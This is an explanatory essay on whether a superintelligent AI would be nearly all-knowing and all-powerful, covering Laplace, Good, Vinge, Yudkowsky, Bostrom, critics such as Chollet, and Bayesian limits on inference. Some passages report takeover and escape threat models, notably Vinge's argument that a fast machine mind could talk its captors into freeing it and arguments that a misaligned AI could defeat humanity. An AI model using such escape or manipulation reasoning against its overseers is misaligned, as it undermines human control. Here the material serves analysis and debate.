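# Does enough intelligence amount to near-omnipotence and near-omniscience? The claim, its origins and its place in arguments about superintelligence

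## What does the claim say, and how strong is it meant to be?

Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that a sufficiently intelligent agent could work out nearly any fact from modest evidence (near-omniscience) and do nearly anything that the laws of physics allow (near-omnipotence). People draw on both claims when they argue that AI systems could improve AI at an accelerating pace (an "intelligence explosion"), or that a system with the wrong goals could defeat humanity. Writers disagree about how strong the claims must be for those arguments to work, partly because they often have different versions in mind. Critics tend to attack only the strongest version, which defenders tend to disclaim.

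### Intelligence and superintelligence

"Intelligence" here means skill at predicting what will happen and at steering events towards a goal. It has little to do with book learning or consciousness. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, explain this definition in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define intelligence by what it does, much as a physicist counts both a rocket motor and a hamster wheel as engines because both turn other forms of energy into motion. By this standard, a stock market does some of what intelligence does, since share prices predict company results better than almost any individual can. So does the chess program Stockfish, which steers the board towards checkmate whatever its human opponent tries.

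Prediction has an objective standard. One can score a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and under this rule she does best, on average, by reporting her true belief. Suppose she thinks rain has an 80% chance. If her score were simply the probability she gave to the true outcome, she would do best to announce 100%, for an average of 0.8, while the honest answer would earn only 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Under the logarithmic rule her best announcement is exactly 80%, and announcing 100% brings an infinite penalty if the day is dry. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good predictors who start from the same information converge on similar forecasts, because there is only one reality to check them against. Equally good steerers can pursue opposite goals, as two able generals can fight on opposite sides, so perfect steering is defined only relative to a goal.

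A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, reported in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, of a mind that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". Other sources define the term differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses the term for something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power and memory, that still obeys physical law.

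Heninger and Johnson's definition suits arguments about limits, because no lesser mind can do what their imagined being cannot. It is poorly suited to forecasts, because something that being could do may be far beyond any machine ever built.

### What "near" takes away

Omnipotence and omniscience are terms from theology, and philosophers of religion have studied their exact meaning closely. On the most extreme reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* tentatively ascribes to Descartes, an omnipotent being could bring about any state of affairs, even a shapeless cube. Aquinas and Maimonides thought this incoherent, because a being could make a shapeless cube only if a shapeless cube were possible, and it isn't. The entry therefore concentrates on maximal power, meaning power that no being could exceed. A being with maximal power could presumably create worlds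 with different laws of nature, so the laws of this world would not limit it. Circumstances would not limit it either, because power in this sense includes opportunity as well as ability.

The near-omnipotence claim includes neither of these. A superintelligence has to work within the actual laws of nature, and it starts with whatever opportunities its surroundings offer. According to AISafety.info's *How powerful would a superintelligence become?*, its power would depend on its cognition, the technology it invented and the resources it controlled, and it might control no resources if people contained it. The claim does keep the breadth of the theological idea. As the Stanford entry points out, an agent that could move a feather into infinitely many positions but could not shift a boulder would have infinitely many powers without being omnipotent. By the same reasoning, superhuman skill in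 one field, however extreme, does not come near omnipotence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* gives a standard definition, on which an omniscient being knows every true proposition. Philosophers dispute whether this includes the future, and some exclude what people will freely choose to do. A near-omniscient superintelligence would miss some truths, and it would also acquire its knowledge differently. Aquinas held that God does not reach truths by deducing them from other truths, whereas a superintelligence has to gather evidence and infer. The near-omniscience claim is therefore about how much can be inferred from limited evidence.

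One of the narrower definitions in the same entry, from the philosopher Bruce Langtry, fits the AI debate better. Langtry would call God omniscient even if God failed to know some truth, as long as no defect or limitation in God's cognitive capacities caused the gap. Applied to machines, this is the idea that a superintelligence would be ignorant only where it lacked evidence, never because it was too slow or unintelligent to interpret the evidence it had.

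### Knowing and doing

Near-omniscience and near-omnipotence do not imply each other. An astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot prevent it. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that Google Maps can predict commute times but cannot clear the traffic. The reviewer objects that defining intelligence to include steering outcomes makes every intelligent system a world-shaping agent by fiat. That is a fair objection to inferring power from good forecasts alone, but it does not apply to a system built to act as well as predict.

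Success without a forecast is just as common. Nobody can predict which days it will snow next winter, so people build houses with roofs and heating that work in any weather. A skilled pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, and so never has to predict a long run of bounces. An agent can often choose a plan that works in many possible futures and adjust it along the way. Proving that nobody can predict a system therefore doesn't prove that nobody can get what they want from it.

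In practice, prediction and steering depend on each other. Learning how the physical world works takes experiments, and an experimenter who discovers halfway through that she needs stronger magnets has to change her plans, which is steering. Steering also requires a rough forecast of what one's actions will do. A builder, for example, has to know that a roof keeps snow out. Reason's reviewer accepts the point about experiments but replies that a weather model able to run them would forecast better and still not control the weather. The reviewer is right that mastering one skill doesn't guarantee mastering the other, even though weakness at one can limit both.

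### Three strengths of the claim

Someone who calls a superintelligence nearly all-knowing and all-powerful may mean any of three things.

| Version | Example sentence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | "A superintelligence would know everything and could do anything." | One unknowable fact or one impossible deed |
| Physics-limited | "A superintelligence could find out or build anything that the laws of physics do not rule out." | A limit with some other source, such as lost evidence or the limits of computation |
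| Human-relative | "A superintelligence would outwit and overpower humanity." | Evidence that greater intelligence gives too small an edge, or that human numbers and resources outweigh it |

Almost nobody defends the literal version of the claim. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau near human level, yet they state that artificial superintelligence "is neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and list limits ranging from the speed of light to theorems of logic. Designers can still use the literal version as a stress test, without believing that an omniscient, omnipotent AI could exist. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks them to imagine that their AI suddenly knew all facts and could ordain any outcome. If disaster would follow, then only the AI's limited knowledge and power had been preventing it, and Yudkowsky suggests writing different code.

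The physics-limited version usually comes with two caveats. The first is that an agent can observe and affect only what lies within its light cone, the parts of space and time that can send signals to it or receive signals from it at or below the speed of light. Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach Earth, so nobody here, however intelligent, can see a solar flare that began five minutes ago or affect the Sun within the next five minutes. The second is that quantum mechanics limits precision. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, there is a limit to how precisely any measurement can determine a particle's position and momentum together, so no agent could start from the perfect snapshot of the world that Laplace gave his imaginary all-knowing intellect.

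This second exclusion may cover much that people can see with the naked eye, as well as facts about single atoms, because small uncertainties grow exponentially in chaotic systems. Neither exclusion covers facts such as what a particular farmer ate on a particular day in 1300. The meal was visible to the naked eye and lies well inside our past light cone, but every readable trace of it may be gone. A defender of the physics-limited version must either hold that a good enough mind could recover the answer or admit a further exception.

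The human-relative version is much weaker. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines part of it precisely. An agent is "efficient" relative to humans if it never makes an error that they could systematically predict. Such an agent might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but no human could know in advance that its estimate would be 10% too high, because the agent could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate. Its strategy also serves its goals at least as well as any that a human could think of, given the options the agent has.

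That last condition matters, because a flawless chess player with only a king left will still lose to a competent opponent with a queen. Efficiency is thus not enough to prevail over humanity, and it may not be necessary. A commenter on the Arbital entry observed that most of the effects people care about do not require a machine that is smarter in every way.

Writers easily slip from one version of the claim to another. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that machines could get near physical limits that human brains fall short of, such as limits on speed of thought. This is closer to the physics-limited version, though it is more about how well a mind could run than about what it could find out or do. A few lines later they add that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions might be enough for a decisive advantage,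 and cite the Spanish conquistadors. That argument is human-relative and needs far weaker premises. The reviewer in Reason nevertheless accuses them of assuming that intelligence translates "directly into omnipotent control", which is a stronger claim than either passage makes.

### Headroom and ceilings

The ceiling of a task is the best performance that any agent could reach, however intelligent. Headroom is the distance between that ceiling and the best human performance. Heninger and Johnson point out that headroom can be small for opposite reasons. One is that the task is easy, as with tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* notes that a competent player who moves first can always force at least a draw. No undiscovered strategy would therefore let a superintelligence beat such a player.

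Even the best possible forecast of distant weather would not be very accurate. Heninger and Johnson (2023) put the useful range of atmospheric simulations at about ten days, after which historical averages for the place were more accurate. If asked whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year, a good meteorologist and a superintelligence would give much the same answer, which is how often it rains there at that time of year.

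On either task, a superintelligence would look roughly equal to people, whatever its advantage elsewhere. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, therefore excludes tasks on which humans are already near the ceiling from his definition of superintelligence. The ceiling also depends on how broadly the task is defined. The Alignment Forum's short entry *rich domain* orders domains from simple to open-ended, and places "real-world tic-tac-toe" beyond chess and Go as purely logical games. A player in a real room can distract or bribe the opponent, and the game's written rules don't limit those options.

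A limit can exist and still be far away. The speed of light caps how fast anything can travel, but it is more than 20 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter, so a car can easily outrun the sprinter while staying far below the cap. The AI researcher Daniel Dewey, quoted in Conn's *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (2015), similarly says that physics and computational complexity set fundamental limits on minds, but that human brains and societies are probably far from them. Heninger and Johnson themselves grant that many tasks still have plenty of room for improvement. Genewein and colleagues add that it is hard to tell from their list of limits whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate.

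Abilities far above human level could still have a ceiling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of extinction from AI, makes the limited claim that there "isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities," which leaves open how high the ceiling is. Chess has a ceiling even though the chess program Stockfish would beat any living grandmaster. Against a perfect opponent, Stockfish could do no better than the result that the starting position already determines.

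## Who made the claim, and how did it enter arguments about superintelligence?

The two halves of the claim have different origins. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an all-knowing intellect in 1814, with no machine in mind. Much later, the statistician I. J. Good and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made arguments about the power of superhuman machines, but neither wrote that such a machine could do everything. Yudkowsky came closest to saying so in 1998, in an essay he has since disowned.

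### Laplace's all-knowing intellect

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace imagined an intellect that knew, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe. If it could also analyse the data, "nothing would be uncertain" to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. He reasoned that each state of the universe is the effect of the state before it, so a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's. The air's motion seems irregular only because people know less about it.

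Laplace used the intellect to explain what a probability is. Suppose that one of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls and the other two hold only white ones. Someone who knows only this should put the chance of drawing a black ball from urn C at one third. Someone who also knows that urn A holds white balls should put it at one half. Urn C is the same in both cases, so the probability depends on what the person knows, and an intellect with complete knowledge would not need probabilities.

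This is literal omniscience about the physical world, but Laplace assumes the intellect already has all the data. He was more cautious about what anyone could infer from limited evidence. If twenty witnesses pass a story down a line and each is 90% reliable, the chance that it arrives intact is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. He thought many supposedly certain historical events would look doubtful if historians applied this test. He also expected human minds to remain "infinitely removed" from the intellect he described, and he said nothing about what it could do with its knowledge.

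Heninger and Johnson suggest that people might get from Laplace to superintelligence by reasoning that, if the world is as predictable as he believed, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to exploit its regularities and excel at anything. That argument also needs the agent to be able to collect the data and turn forecasts into control, and Laplace supplied neither premise. Vinge, at least, does not seem to have taken the idea from Laplace. His 1993 essay on superhuman machines lists thirty sources, and Laplace is not among them.

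### Good's last invention and Vinge's benevolent gods

Good was a statistician on Alan Turing's codebreaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that would far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

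Good's reasoning behind that phrase requires only that the machine invent better than people do, leaving human inventors nothing to add. Out of context, the phrase can sound like a promise that the machine would invent everything. He defines the machine's ability relative to humans, and the standard is modest because it compares the machine with any one person rather than with humanity combined. He also attached a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". At least one online collection of Good's quotations cuts the sentence off before that condition, which turns a warning into a plain prediction of benefits.

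Good did use religious language when he wrote that people would probably construct the "deus ex machina in his own image", a pun on the god that ancient playwrights lowered onto the stage by crane to rescue the plot. But he had engineering in mind. He wanted to take some of the "magic" out of the brain by explaining how groups of neurons work together, and he thought even components pulsing a million times faster than the brain's would have to do a great deal of work in parallel. He also thought someone would probably build the machine before 2000.

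Vinge took up Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might not reach a single human insight in a thousand years. Yet he thought speed alone would defeat any attempt to lock up a machine. If your captors thought a million times more slowly than you, you could plan for a year in about half a minute of their time, and sooner or later you would find some helpful-sounding advice that got you out.

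That argument is human-relative, since the machine only has to outwit its captors. Vinge's most extravagant passage also describes an enormous but finite advantage. He pictured a willing servant with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. A world of such servants would be full of "benevolent gods". He ended the paper with a line from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who wrote that a mind turns into God once it grows "beyond the scale of our comprehension". By that standard, a human might count as a god to a dog, because the test depends on what the observer can comprehend.

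Vinge also stressed that nobody could know what would follow. He reported that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" whenever they tried to imagine a world with superhuman minds. This unpredictability may have done more than the talk of gods to make the claim seem unlimited. If nobody can foresee what a mind will do, nobody can name a task it will fail at, and a reader can easily take that to mean it will succeed at everything.

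Both men influenced the organisation now called MIRI. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and colleagues open with Good's proposal and cite Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil for the later name, "the Singularity".

### Yudkowsky's early essays

Yudkowsky was still a teenager when he wrote *Singularity Analysis* (1998), which lists reasons why superintelligences might leave the human world much as it is and rates the plausibility of each. He rated a "basic upper limit" on intelligence "not plausible", but he meant a limit close to human level, of the kind a novelist might invent to keep enhanced characters recognisably human. The rating can be mistaken for the literal version of the claim when quoted alone. He noted that self-improvement might continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or die out at some level "unimaginably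 far above human intelligence", but did not choose between these outcomes. He thought absolute limits were unlikely, though he admitted that he couldn't see that far. He also conceded that the philosopher Max More could be right to expect AI to stall around human level, at least for a while.

He made bolder claims about power. He gave a "moderate probability" to superintelligences finding our universe "easily escapable" and leaving it. This goes further than even the physics-limited version of the claim, because known physics includes no way to leave the universe. He also expected them to eliminate ordinary large-scale matter because he considered it wasteful. He wrote that a basketball in flight uses septillions of particles, which could serve as parts of a computer, to perform one simple calculation of the ball's path.

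On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", so the 1998 essay is good evidence of where the strong version came from but not of what he believes now.

Yudkowsky still made strong claims in his later writing. In a chapter drafted for a book on global catastrophic risks, he considered an AI with good goals and molecular nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom (Yudkowsky, 2006). He presumed that it could solve any problem that can be solved either by moving atoms or by creative thinking. This comes close to stating the physics-limited version of near-omnipotence. But the claim assumes nanotechnology as well as intelligence, and it covers only problems that can be solved in one of those two ways. Yudkowsky does not say how many can.

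The best-known essay from this period is MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2007. He imagines observers studying the ancestors of humans five million years ago, soft creatures with no claws, armour or venom. The observers are sure that these creatures will never cut stone, because they cannot secrete steel. They also rule out melting metal, because the creatures' bodies are not hot enough, and altering DNA, because their fingers are too big. Humans eventually did all of these things indirectly, even though the observers were right about their bodies. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue against people who think that an AI could do nothing interesting over the internet unless somebody built it a robot body.

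He then lists achievements that together sound like too much to promise, including a trip to Mars, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and cures for cancer and ageing. He considers it "a serious failure of imagination" to think intelligence could achieve only these.

Yudkowsky neither states a limit in the essay nor claims that there is none. His story shows that a confident list of impossibilities can be badly wrong, but not that every item on it must be. An observer who had said that these creatures would never outrun light would have been right so far. Yudkowsky also credits the brain with feats that took thousands of generations of shared learning and many tools. A year later, in *That Alien Message*, he acknowledged a theoretical limit on inference but put it far above anything human scientists achieve.

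### From Bostrom to the present

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much wider audience. He credits Good as perhaps the first to set out the essentials of the scenario, and he quotes the passage with its condition about docility. He defines superintelligence relative to humans. He also conjectures that continued research would eventually deliver every important capability that technology can provide. This is closer to the physics-limited version, but it describes a civilisation over the long run, not a single agent. Popular adaptations followed, such as *Superintelligence FAQ*, which reports that Elon Musk called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million to study the danger.

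Yudkowsky and Soares now appeal to physics mainly to show how far a mind could surpass the human brain. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that physics permits geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than people. The fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch a billion times or more. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike, each chain of operations could do the work of a million spikes a second, which is 10,000 times the neuron's rate.

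They offer this as a conservative illustration of what is possible, not as a prediction of how much hardware a full simulation of a neuron would need. The illustration is also only about speed. A mind that thought 10,000 times faster would reach its conclusions sooner but would still have to wait for a slow experiment to finish.

The boldest current wording comes from AISafety.info, a site that answers the public's questions about AI risk. *What could a superintelligent AI do?* says that a superintelligent AI could do anything we can imagine humanity doing, and more, and that the laws of physics are the "only hard limit". It adds that current physics might be wrong about where that limit lies. Physicists trusted Newton's account of gravity until Einstein replaced it, and a superintelligence might find similar gaps in today's theories. If faster-than-light travel turned out to be possible,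 for example, an AI could affect things outside what we now take to be its light cone.

Elsewhere, AISafety.info makes a more careful claim than on its page about physics. It asks readers to picture a billion perfectly coordinated geniuses thinking at a million times human speed, then lists things that such a system still could not do, such as quickly solving "NP-hard" problems, a class that includes planning the shortest route through a large number of cities. That limit would come from mathematics, so physics cannot be the only hard limit. *Human-level is not the limit* also says that an advanced system would not be "infinitely intelligent, or capable of solving any problem".

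### Is superintelligence a god in disguise?

Some critics think that believers in superintelligence have reinvented God. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the software developer Maciej Ceglowski called the belief a kind of religion and described its imagined AI as omnipotent and omniscient, the traditional attributes of God. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), complained that people treat intelligence as a power to solve any problem. He pointed out that real knowers, unlike Laplace's intellect, have to gather information one subject at a time.

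The journalist John Horgan, introducing an interview in Scientific American, cited Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines and the geneticist Francis Collins's belief that Jesus rose from the dead as examples of smart people believing things he finds preposterous. He also admitted that an earlier interview had gone badly because he wrongly assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

Good and Vinge both used religious vocabulary, so the critics did not invent it. The investor Ian Hogarth popularised the phrase "God-like AI" in a 2023 essay for the *Financial Times* that urged companies to slow down. But the vocabulary overstates what these writers claimed. Hogarth applied the phrase to a computer that learns without supervision and can transform the world around it, a description that also largely fits humanity. The resemblance to religion does not settle what machines could do either, because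 people might hope for a saviour and also be right that a computer could outwit them.

In 2017, François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, wrote that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that confers "almost supernatural capabilities". Yudkowsky replied that the phrase is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view (MIRI, 2017). He gave the example of showing an air conditioner's design to somebody in 1517, who could not tell that it would cool a house because nobody yet knew how the pressure and temperature of a gas are related. The machine would seem like magic even though it breaks no law of nature.

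Yudkowsky also wrote that even the smartest mind could not expand faster than light, and that it would stop growing when it ran out of atoms and "negentropy", roughly the energy available to do work. But he denied that a limited mind must be harmless. He compared it to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but would still kill someone standing near it in a fireproof suit. He also said he knew of no major technical writer in the field, himself and Bostrom included, who thought that a mind could solve problems independently of its surroundings. Chollet was right that Yudkowsky expects enormous power from intelligence, but wrong if he meant that Yudkowsky thinks it needs nothing from the outside world.

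Chollet's better objection does not depend on the strong version of the claim. He argued that if power grew in proportion to intelligence, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be solving the great unsolved problems and taking over the world, and they are not. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains are close variants of one design, so differences among people are little guide to what a different design could do. The smartest chimpanzees never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer that humans couldn't. Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree here about the human-relative version, and the history of the idea cannot settle the question.

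It is less clear whose claims other critics are answering. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist and AI researcher Dan Roberts complains that extreme scenarios focus on what is logically possible instead of what is physically possible. His complaint fits Yudkowsky's 1998 remarks about escaping the universe, but not his reply to Chollet or the supplement to his book with Soares, which both assume that physical limits apply.

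Heninger and Johnson write that people often "implicitly" assume that a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power, but they name nobody who does. An implicit assumption is hard to document, and some readers may well hold this one. They also suspect that the prospect of superintelligence takes up too much of people's thinking, citing Wulfson's *The tyranny of the god scenario* (2018). A commenter on their post objected that they had merged two separate claims. The commenter believed that there is ample headroom above humans, but also that a superintelligence would not be omniscient.

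### Which version each camp holds

None of these writers now defends the literal version, and critics who attack it are mostly objecting to tone or to an essay from 1998. Yudkowsky, Soares and AISafety.info accept something close to the physics-limited version as a description of what machines might eventually do. But Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the human-relative version when they argue that AI is dangerous. Chollet disputes that version too, because he thinks a mind's surroundings limit what it can achieve.

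There is also a position in between, which people on both sides tend to overlook. The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* has a section headed "superintelligence is not omnipotence", in which the writer would bet their life savings on the chess program AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together. Kaj Sotala takes a similar position on knowledge in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). He grants that there are "very real limits to prediction", but concludes from research on human expertise that AI could still improve substantially on human thinking and might master fields that are currently too hard for people.

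## How much can a perfect reasoner learn from a little evidence?

The main argument for near-omniscience is that if scientists use only a tiny part of the information in their data, a much better reasoner might learn from a few observations what took them centuries. Probability theory can be used to check this argument because it limits how much any reasoner can learn from an observation. The limit is easily high enough to allow the human-relative version of the claim, in which a superintelligence learns far more than people would from the same evidence. The physics-limited version, in which it could work out nearly any fact, also requires the evidence to contain the answer.

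### Bits of evidence

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising beliefs. A reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability, multiplies it by how probable the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a friend flips a coin that you think is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If it lands heads, the odds become 2 to 1 that it has two heads, because a two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time. After ten heads in a row, the odds are 1,024 to 1.

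One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis. A hypothesis that starts as one of a million equally likely candidates needs about 20 bits to become as probable as all its rivals combined, since 2 to the 20th power is 1,048,576. Seven more bits would raise its probability to about 99%. A reliable answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the remaining candidates in half also provides one bit, so 20 such questions can identify one item among a million.

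Most yes-or-no questions eliminate less than half of the possibilities on average. Suppose the reasoner thinks the answer will be "yes" with probability p. A "yes" eliminates the hypotheses that predicted "no", whose combined probability was 1 − p, and a "no" eliminates those that predicted "yes", whose combined probability was p. On average she eliminates 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half only when p is 1/2. A question with a 1% chance of a "yes" eliminates 99% of the possibilities if the answer is "yes", but only about 2% on average. Yudkowsky states this limit in *That Alien Message* and adds two more. A redundant message conveys no more information than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it.

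These limits matter even when there is a lot of data. A single uncompressed webcam frame, 640 by 480 pixels with 24 bits per pixel, holds more than seven million bits, and 20 bits can be enough to pick out one hypothesis in a million. But bits only help if they would differ depending on which hypothesis is true. A pixel that would have had the same colour under every candidate law of gravity doesn't help to choose between those laws.

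### Solomonoff induction

Bayes's rule does not say which hypotheses to consider or how probable each one is at the start. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, answers both questions:

1. Choose a programming language and write the observations as a string of 0s and 1s.
2. Treat every possible program in that language as a hypothesis about what is producing the string.
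3. Give each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that an 11-bit program gets half the weight of a 10-bit one.
4. Discard every program whose output disagrees with the observations so far.
5. Predict the next bit by a weighted vote of the programs that remain.

Suppose the string is "01" repeated 500 times. A program that prints "01" forever is very short. A program that prints "01" exactly 500 times and then switches to 0s fits the data equally well, but it needs extra instructions, and each extra bit halves its weight. The weighted prediction therefore strongly favors another "01". Yudkowsky notes in his 2017 reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, that the method can learn any sequence that a compact program generates. The choice of programming language changes the amount of evidence needed only by a bounded amount.

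No computer can carry out the fourth step in full. Some programs run forever without printing the next bit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. A program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps might print the right bit on the next step, or never. A computer can approximate the ideal by running more programs for longer, but there is no general way to determine how close it has come. There are also far too many programs to run. About 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 bits are possible, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yudkowsky calls the method "utterly intractable". It sets a limit on inference but doesn't show how close a real machine could get to that limit.

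### The alien message and the falling apple

*That Alien Message* is a short story with an argument in the middle. Yudkowsky imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day stars across the galaxy start to brighten or dim, timed so that people on Earth see one change each second. They read the changes as 1s and 0s. Each group of 32 bits closely resembles the group before it, and the whole pattern nearly repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid 512 groups wide. The changes stop after a month and a half, when 4,194,304 bits have arrived.

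Scientists' two main theories are that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. To avoid fooling themselves, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives, which fits the picture theory and rules out the leading automaton theories. A third shows how the objects accelerate. The grids turn out to be frames of a video sent by rather unintelligent beings who are probably running this Earth as a simulation. Humanity works out their physics and psychology and outwits them within three of their days, which last half a billion years for the humans. The story uses humanity to represent a superintelligence dealing with beings like us.

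Yudkowsky then applies the lesson to the real world, claiming that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame. Einstein's theory, in which gravity is the curvature of space and time, would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not favoured over Newton's mechanics. The superintelligence might even guess the theory from one frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. One LessWrong reader later remembered the passage as making the much stronger claim that a superintelligence could infer the laws of physics from a single frame.

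He is also more cautious about the limit than the apple example suggests. He would bet, though not at very extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to making full use of its data. The story supports the human-relative version of the claim better than any stronger version. It is fiction, so he could make sure the message had a solution, and his characters spend ten years on each frame.

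### What the apple does not show

In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a detailed rebuttal. Titotal takes the passage to mean that three frames would make Newtonian gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. That is more than Yudkowsky wrote, and titotal admits that other readings are possible. But titotal argues that the important question is whether the frames would give the machine knowledge it could use, since a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations.

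Titotal grants that a good reasoner would learn a lot from a few frames. If the apple has turned slightly between two frames, marks near the middle of the red patch will have moved further than marks near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can reveal acceleration. The value of further frames then falls quickly, as Yudkowsky's own rule about redundant messages implies. Once 20 frames have established that the apple accelerates steadily, the 21st adds little and the 2,001st almost nothing.

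A bigger problem is that a falling apple does not reveal Newton's law, under which every mass attracts every other. Two apples dropped side by side fall together and do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against such a law. Titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. The force between them is

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

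Dividing the gravitational force between the apples by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other. The acceleration in titotal's post is ten times too small, so in otherwise empty space the apples would collide after little more than a day, rather than the five days given in the post.

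The correction doesn't change the argument. If each pixel covers a millimetre, 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the gravitational attraction. Henry Cavendish needed purpose-built equipment to measure the attraction between two balls in 1798: a 160 kg weight, a balance that twisted under tiny forces, and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

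To explain the apple's fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner must also suppose an off-screen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in view. Several rival explanations need no such object. The camera could be aboard an accelerating spaceship, the ground could exert a constant force on everything, or objects could have some unseen property like electric charge. Even a reasoner who accepted attraction could not tell how it varies with distance. The Earth's pull changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall, so an inverse-square law and an inverse-cube law would look the same on a webcam.

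General relativity is even harder to infer. At the Earth's surface, it corrects Newton's predictions by about 7 parts in 10 billion, or less than a nanometre over a one-metre fall. The evidence that persuaded physicists came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit rotates by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38), and an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Light grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers confirmed by photographing stars during an eclipse.

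Titotal then reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner who deduced general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about what produced them.

### Thinking of a theory, ranking it and relying on it

Titotal also posted the essay on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, where one commenter pointed out that any observation that fits Newton's law of gravity this roughly also fits general relativity. The commenter argued that the choice between them depends on which is simpler, and that a mind used to curved geometry might find Einstein's short equation at least as natural as Newton's. Titotal answered that a constant downward pull is simpler than either and reproduces the video just as well. The commenter thought this confused a law that is easy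 to simulate with a law that is simple to state. Titotal eventually conceded that general relativity might be the simplest theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, which a reasoner with three frames of video would not. The commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim.

Another commenter guessed that the known laws of physics might fit into less than a kilobyte, while a few images supply megabytes of data. But a program that reproduces the video must also specify that there is a planet with apples on it and a camera pointing at one of them, and a third commenter argued that this takes far more space than the laws do. Solomonoff induction weighs programs by their total length, so it might give more weight to stranger laws if they made the rest of the description shorter.

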